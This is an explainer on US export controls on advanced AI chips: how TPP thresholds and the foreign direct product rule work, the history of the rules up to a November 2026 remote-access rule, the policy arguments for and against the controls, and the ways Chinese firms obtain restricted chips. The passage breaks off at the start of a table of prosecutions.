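# US export controls on advanced AI chips: do they work, what do they cost, and could talent policy replace them?

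## What do the chip controls restrict, and how do they work?

US export controls on AI chips prohibit anyone from selling the most powerful AI processors to China, or to a number of other countries, without the US government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It issued the first set in October 2022, chiefly to keep American computing power out of Chinese military AI, and has revised them repeatedly since, mostly to tighten them, but also to loosen them in 2025 and 2026. The rules also cover the fast memory that the chips need, the machines used to make chips and, since November 2026, some data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

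### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply tables of numbers and add up the products. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training or running it consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. An ordinary processor does a handful of these operations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do almost 2,000 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

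One such chip is nowhere near enough to train a large model. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose details Meta published, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

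Meta put the training time for its 405-billion-parameter model at about 31 million H100 hours. That is about 3,500 years on a single H100 chip, or about eleven weeks on the roughly 16,000 that Meta used. Running a copy of the finished model takes fewer chips. At 16 bits per parameter, the model fills 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so each copy needs eleven chips just to store it. A company with millions of users runs many copies. "Compute" is the field's word for the processing capacity available for training and running models.

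Chips seldom reach their maximum arithmetic rate. Meta's ran at well under half of theirs, partly because they had to wait for data from memory or from one another. Buyers therefore also need to consider memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is running, because the chips must read the parameters repeatedly as the answer grows. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

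Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both in California, design most of the AI chips on the world market, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. Engineers lay out the circuits with software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. Even a chip that never passes through the United States therefore depends heavily on American technology.

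### How a US rule binds a Taiwanese factory

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can put rules into effect without first asking for public comment, and several of the chip rules took effect on or close to the day they were published.

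BIS keeps a list of controlled products, which includes AI chips under entry 3A090, and specifies which countries sellers need a licence to export each product to. Whether this requirement is effectively a ban depends on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, which amounts to a ban for commercial sellers. Under "case-by-case review", they may approve the application. The most important relaxation so far, in January 2026, changed only the review policy and left all the chips on the list.

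A second instrument, the Entity List, restricts exports by buyer instead of by product. It names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence, whatever their country's general status. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so neither instrument would reach far if it applied only to goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign-made goods. It covers a product if the maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Every advanced chip factory meets that description. One version of the rule applies to AI chips as such, and others apply to particular buyers on the Entity List. According to *More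 Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) needs a BIS licence before it may send the thirteen entities the chips it has made for them. A Chinese company can therefore design an AI chip with no American parts and still be unable to have it made at TSMC.

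US officials have no police powers in Taiwan, but BIS can fine a company that violates the rule or cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. A modern chip plant would not run for long without them. TSMC also depends on American customers for most of its revenue. When the United States applied an earlier version of the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

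A foundry cannot always tell how a customer's chip will be used or whom the customer represents. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. If BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, then the foundry or the packaging firm must have grounds for treating the chip as anything else.

### Total processing performance

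To decide which chips fall under entry 3A090, BIS uses a measure of its own, total processing performance (TPP). The definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count one multiplication with its addition as two operations. With the figures on a manufacturer's data sheet the formula becomes simpler: operations per second, in trillions, times bit length. Nvidia gives the H100 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip works at half the speed and the result is the same, which is the purpose of multiplying by the bit length. One trap is that data sheets often print a figure twice as high, valid only for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS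 does not count that.

The same sum for five chips, with figures from Nvidia's and AMD's data sheets, gives the following.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | below the TPP thresholds; licence needed under a separate order |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | case-by-case review |
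| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. BIS reviews the application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Otherwise, there is a presumption of denial. In the table, the MI325X is just below these upper limits, and the B200 is far above them. The B200 is Nvidia's next generation after the H200 and has 2.3 times the H200's TPP.

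Chips with a TPP below 4,800 face a further test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each under the limit, for the buyer to recombine. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 need a licence at fairly low densities, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more need one at higher densities. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both the 2,400 TPP threshold and the density threshold of 3.2 that applies to its class. It has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of roughly 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

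TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but a higher memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models, as opposed to training them, than its TPP suggests.

### From the first rule to the H20 affair

BIS set the thresholds in its first rule, of 7 October 2022, to cover Nvidia's A100, then the best AI chip in wide use. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 has a score of 4,992 and a bandwidth of exactly 600. The same rule put controls on chipmaking equipment for advanced Chinese factories and barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second but the same processing speed. Nvidia could legally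 sell these chips to Chinese companies, which bought them.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the interconnect speed criterion with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The H800, which has the same TPP as the H100, immediately fell under the controls. The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia developed the H20 in response.

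In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The main additions were a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), controls on two dozen more types of manufacturing tool, and about 140 new names on the Entity List. A Chinese firm that can make a processor still needs HBM to produce a usable AI chip.

The Biden administration's last and most ambitious step was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export AI chips to any country. Eighteen close allies would have been nearly exempt, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other embargoed states would have received no chips. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed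 AI models, the first time BIS had treated a trained model as a controlled good. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments and two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

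In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. Such a letter binds the company that receives it without BIS having to amend the published thresholds. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent share.

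### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into regulation on 15 January. It moves the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that certain conditions are met.

The most consequential condition is a cap on volume. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the model went on sale there. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. Because the cap applies to each model separately, it stops growing when American buyers move on to the next generation. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot use this route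 for a new model made only for China, as the H20 was.

The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equal or better chips for US users. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test at least a sample from each batch in every shipment, and must do so in the United States before the shipment leaves. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

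Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not be used for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and neither users with those purposes nor companies on the Entity List may access them remotely. The buyer must describe how it checks its customers and secures the building where the chips are kept. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. It is hard to see how BIS would verify most of this once the chips are in China. Under the rule, BIS is to "routinely confirm" the certifications by methods it chooses, but it gets no right of inspection in China.

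The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centres outside China and Macau. A Chinese firm therefore has some chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai, but almost none for the same chips in Malaysia. BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year.

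The 25 per cent charge does not appear in the rule. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), from Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, describes it as a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States to be tested before it can go on to China, and the government can charge an import duty on entry.

### The November 2026 rule

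All these rules applied to shipping chips, not to renting out access to them. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence. For example, a Chinese developer could use thousands of H100s in Southeast Asia that it was not allowed to buy.

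The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against this practice in mid-November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "AI". The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

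The rule covers renting by attaching a condition to the chips, rather than by declaring renting to be an export. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when the use changes. For example, an operator that bought its chips for European customers and later lets Chinese ones exceed the limit needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign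 goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

The limit allows at most 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 333 B200s. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run would have taken more than four and a half years on 757 H100s, so the limit rules out training on that scale, but smaller runs are still possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for its V3 model of December 2024, which 757 H800s could complete in about five months.

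The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads over a network as one system, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing a large site into small ones on paper. Customers spread over sites without such links seem to fall outside it. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key points on which companies should consider sending comments. Data centres that provided this much compute to Chinese customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of such past arrangements significant but contestable.

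The rule also requires a licence to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will be diverted to unlicensed buyers. There is an exception for buyers with US headquarters or a US parent, if they qualify and the exporter reports the shipment. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

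The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restores the older licence requirements for the countries BIS covered in 2023. It keeps two parts of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and a licence exemption called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. BIS also narrowed the ways a foundry can rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is a data-centre chip, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

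### The bills in Congress

The controls described so far are regulations, which BIS can change again without asking Congress. Three bills would put parts of them into statute. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that the sponsors were already trying to attach the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. On 8 December Representative Mike Rogers released the defence bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it includes all three measures and expected a House vote as early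 as that week. As of 9 December none of the three was law.

The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit the export of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These exports are already barred in practice, but the Act would prevent any administration from reversing the ban by rule or by letter during that time. It would still allow licences for weaker chips such as the H200, with added conditions. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) that the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports do not reduce American supply or open the chips to unauthorised remote users, and that it could not give blanket approvals. Faisal (2026) adds in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security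 Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The House had already voted for that requirement, by 369 to 22, in a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make either location tracking or inventory checks compulsory for the advanced AI chips that companies sell abroad, so that sellers and officials could notice when a chip is no longer at its licensed location.

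The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and is aimed at allied governments as much as at China. The Netherlands and Japan run their own export controls, and ASML and Tokyo Electron can still sell China some machines that American policy would withhold. According to Faisal, the bill would give the allies 150 days to match their rules to American ones. McGuire said that negotiators had softened the original version, but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China. For example, negotiators weakened the rule on maintenance, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in Chinese factories, which the earlier draft had banned.

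## Why restrict chips, and why do critics want the restrictions dropped?

Whether Congress should make the controls harder to undo depends on their purpose, and American officials have given more than one since 2022. Some critics argue that the controls fail to keep chips from China, while others argue that they succeed and that this harms the United States. Most of the critics discussed below would keep at least some restrictions.

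### The official aims

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for the restrictions in the preamble to its October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make faster military decisions, to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to do the calculations for designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens. The preamble does not mention superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, although that idea dominates the later debate.

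These uses would justify refusing chips to the Chinese army, but the rule covers every buyer in China. The link is military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's effort to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industry. The argument then needs three premises:

1. Advanced chips significantly improve China's weapons, intelligence work and surveillance.
2. Because of military-civil fusion, a seller cannot reliably tell which goods will end up in military use.
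3. A licence requirement for the whole country keeps chips from the military in numbers that matter.

Nine days before BIS issued the rule, Rakesh Kumar, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, disputed the last of these. He argued in *Chip bans on countries like China will hurt the U.S.* (Kumar, 2022) that China could find substitutes at a higher price. He said the extra cost would hurt Chinese makers of consumer devices, but an army would pay it.

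Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already described a broader aim that September. He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This aim is a reason to restrict chips even if they are never put to military use.

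The January 2026 rule moved policy back towards the sliding scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions on H200 sales should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is a much less demanding goal than keeping the largest possible lead. When it announced the November 2026 rule, the Bureau also said that the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, which favours selling more.

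Whether smuggling means the controls have failed depends on their aim. A few thousand smuggled chips could probably serve a weapons laboratory for years. That would be a serious failure if the aim is to deny chips to the Chinese military, but it matters much less if the aim is to keep China's total computing power well below America's. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* takes the more tolerant view of leaks, arguing that the controls should prolong an American advantage through a critical period of AI development and were not designed to be watertight forever.

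### Why chips?

Building advanced AI takes data, algorithms, researchers, electricity and chips, and a government that wants to slow a rival could in principle try to restrict any of them. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. The parameters of Llama 3.1 fit on a portable drive, while the H100s that Meta trained it on draw about 11 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries.

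Chips are physical objects, so customs officers can look for them and exporters can count them. BIS can also regulate most of the world's supply through a handful of designers, factories and equipment makers, which it could never do with data or ideas.

The case for restricting chips depends on AI needing many of them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI and the American Dream* that compute is likely to decide the AI competition, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

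### The argument from powerful AI

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that came close to some of the best American ones at a lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, concluded that they had become more important. The essay's argument comes down to five premises:

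1. Training a model with more compute makes it better, in a fairly predictable way.
2. When training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. China can neither make nor smuggle millions of comparable chips in that time.
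5. Whoever has such AI first may be able to turn a short lead into a lasting one, because the AI can help to build its successors.

Amodei uses the point about efficiency to answer critics who cite DeepSeek. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If someone halves the cost of training, a developer could reach 40 per cent for $5 million, but it will usually still spend $10 million and get a better model. A rival with a tenth of the chips also improves if it adopts the same method, but it still has a tenth of the effective compute. Amodei guessed that such methods cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year, so a cheap model from DeepSeek was roughly to be expected.

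Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. On this view, the controls were never going to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Amodei was less sure about the lasting lead and called it only a possibility. Amodei also wrote that the goal is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. A limit on chips cannot separate military work from medical and scientific work, since the same data centre can do both.

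Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar case without committing to a date. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he says the controls are meant to maximise the American advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. He puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with enough compute to match the largest run one year would have about 1/74 of what it needed three years later if its supply stayed constant.

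McGuire also holds that compute is the only American advantage over China. He writes that China "either equals or surpasses the United States" in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. If so, selling China the chips gives that advantage away. But the premise is contestable, and it also supports the case for competing for researchers instead, because a country that is merely level in talent has good reason to recruit more.

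### Leaks and better software

The most technical of the critics are three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that:

1. Chinese developers get controlled chips anyway, by stockpiling, smuggling or renting them.
2. With good software, they can also train leading models on the weaker chips that the rules allow.
3. If BIS tightens the rules, manufacturers will design new chips just under the new limits, and the cycle will start again.

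Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it trained the model on H20s, which were legal to buy at the time. To reduce computation, its engineers used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. They also stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 where they could and split the model across many chips with the DeepSpeed software library.

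The example shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but the restriction may still have held Tencent back. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. By BIS's measure, its peak arithmetic rate is only 15 per cent of the H100's, so Tencent would have needed nearly seven H20s to match the rate of one H100. The software also gave China no advantage. Google introduced the 16-bit number format and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, and American developers can use both on better chips.

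A stronger form of the argument is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers better at economising. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress in this way. That is true only if the extra efficiency helps Chinese developers more than the missing chips would have, and American developers don't copy it.

Gupta and colleagues want the government to move away from broad hardware controls and instead identify the uses of AI that endanger public safety. Officials would then set benchmarks for those uses and train models on limited hardware to estimate what Chinese developers can do. This would help the United States understand Chinese AI but would not slow its development.

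### Selling to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, are the best-known advocates of selling. Their argument is about what Chinese companies buy when they cannot buy from Nvidia. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Chinese developers would go on choosing American chips if they could get them.
2. Those sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it costly to switch.
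3. Without American chips, the same money and effort go to Huawei and other Chinese makers, which become able to replace Nvidia in China and then compete with it abroad.
4. That loss outweighs whatever China gains from having more compute now.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets out much of this reasoning in *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025). It says that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, and that the controls have sped up China's efforts to close the gap. ITIF would still keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems, but it argues that the April 2025 restriction on the H20 went too far.

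The effect of the controls depends heavily on how good Chinese chips are. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. If he is right, refusing to sell deprives China of little and loses Nvidia its customers there. McGuire thinks Huang is badly wrong. He estimates that, even on generous assumptions, the chips Huawei produced in 2025 had about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. If Huawei is that far behind, the controls deprive China of a great deal of computing power, and Chinese chips are less likely to replace Nvidia's soon.

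The argument also works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips. China has refused some American chips it could have bought, including the H20. McGuire considers this a negotiating tactic. If it is instead a settled policy of self-reliance, offering more chips will not create the dependence that Huang and Sacks want. Both sides have commercial interests in this dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

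### Is very powerful AI near?

Another argument grants that strict controls might once have made sense. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, a history of the chip industry. Miller traces the 2022 controls to a judgement by the National Security Council that progress in AI would come from advanced chips. The article reasons as follows:

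1. The toughest controls are justified only if superintelligence is close and depends on chips that only the United States has.
2. AI progress has levelled off, so superintelligence is not close.
3. Meanwhile, the controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave room for improving Chinese chips.

It concludes that the government should loosen the controls along the lines of the January 2026 rule, with a cap on volume and checks on buyers. It does not propose abolishing them.

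According to the article, published on 26 February 2026, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs, and the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. Results from the following months contradict this. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the leading models were easy to tell apart on this test.

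Progress in mathematics was faster still. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science relied on. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

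Some of the progress has direct military value. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. Codebreaking is part of signals intelligence, which BIS listed among its military concerns in 2022.

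So AI progress did not level off, but it is less clear whether superintelligence is close. Amodei's forecast does not expire for another year, and the best agent still fails on more than half of the freelance projects. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that two strong models, asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, achieved 15 and 2 per cent of that method's gain. This is weak evidence that AI can build its own successors. It is also unclear from the year's results how much of the progress came from more chips and how much from better methods, and the case for the controls depends on chips making a real difference.

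The other doubtful premise is that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close. The military argument of 2022 does not depend on superintelligence being close, and neither does the analysis that the Brookings article starts from, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs*. In it, Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) ask separately whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If China is racing, they judge export controls as follows.

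| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them | Useless if China has its own source of compute; otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI progress reaches a limit | Still valuable for slowing China, if they do not hinder American sales elsewhere | Less useful, and possibly harmful to the spread of American systems |

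The case for the controls depends more on whether Chinese developers can quickly reproduce American advances without American chips than on whether superintelligence is coming soon. If they can't, even someone who expects no superintelligence can favour the controls. Someone who expects it soon can still doubt them if China can copy a breakthrough by stealing a model, training its own on an American model's answers, or using Chinese chips.

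### Competing for people instead

The remaining argument is about researchers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and senior editor of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote after the first controls that "tech wars are ultimately won by innovation", which takes money and people. Vardi notes in *How Not to Win a Tech War* that about 65 per cent of doctoral students in computing in North America came from abroad, and estimates that most of them were Chinese. The United States was therefore relying partly on Chinese talent to compete with China. Vardi wants the United States to keep welcoming foreign researchers and to attract more Americans to doctoral study, which pays about a third of a starting salary in the computing industry.

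Vardi reports the criticism that separating the two markets will hurt American companies, but does not ask for an end to the controls. Kumar does oppose them, on the ground that it is better to "run faster" than to try to trip an opponent. What Kumar would put in their place is innovation in general, though, and the article proposes no change to immigration rules. The full argument for replacing chip controls with talent policy joins Kumar's conclusion to Vardi's reasons. It needs the following premises:

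1. Recruiting researchers would do more for the American position in AI than limiting China's chips.
2. Changes in American policy would attract and keep many more of them.
3. The controls get in the way of those changes, or use up money or political effort that they need.

Without the last premise, the government can both restrict chips and attract talent. Sullivan proposed doing both in the 2022 speech where he called for the largest possible lead. The second of the speech's four "pillars" was developing and attracting talent, and the third was protecting technology. He called America's ability to attract the world's best scientists and engineers an advantage "that's ours to lose". BIS also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for AI chips and the related technology, so an American chip designer did not need a licence under that requirement to share the technology with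 a Chinese engineer on its staff in the United States.

The two policies could still conflict in practice. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to counter Chinese threats to national security. Vardi describes how it brought several prosecutions that ended in acquittals and gave scientists of Chinese origin reasons to leave. The programme was separate from the chip controls, and a government could restrict chips without repeating it. But if the controls add to the same climate of suspicion, they could drive away some of the researchers the United States wants to attract.

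## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies obtain restricted AI chips in four main ways. They buy chips before a rule takes effect, buy them through subsidiaries outside China, rent them in foreign data centres, or get them from smugglers who work through front companies and third countries. Stockpiling is legal, and most renting was legal until November 2026. Smuggling is the best documented because prosecutors have to describe it in court, but it is not necessarily the largest source.

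### Stockpiles, subsidiaries and rented chips

A company that expects new restrictions can order early. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024. BIS tightened the rules that October, and the government told Nvidia to comply immediately, without the usual notice period, so many of those chips never arrived. Chips already in China stayed in use. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after Nvidia had to stop selling that chip in China. But a stockpile loses value every year because it does not grow while American developers move on to faster chips.

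Until the October 2023 rule covered Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a Chinese company could also have chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. To comply with the rule, a seller has to find out who ultimately owns each buyer, and a buyer with a Chinese parent has a reason to hide it. BIS issued guidance on this gap for overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026.

The controls also do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms on American soil, as McGuire points out. For example, companies can sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, even though Inspur is on the Entity List. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced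 chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them by renting them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, in servers that Aivres had sold to an Indonesian telecoms company. At the time, the rental itself did not require a licence. At 36,000 TPP (total processing performance) per chip, the chips provide about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times what the November 2026 rule now allows a data centre to provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

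### The prosecutions

The main American cases differ widely in size and in how much prosecutors have proved.

| Case | Chips | Value, according to prosecutors | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
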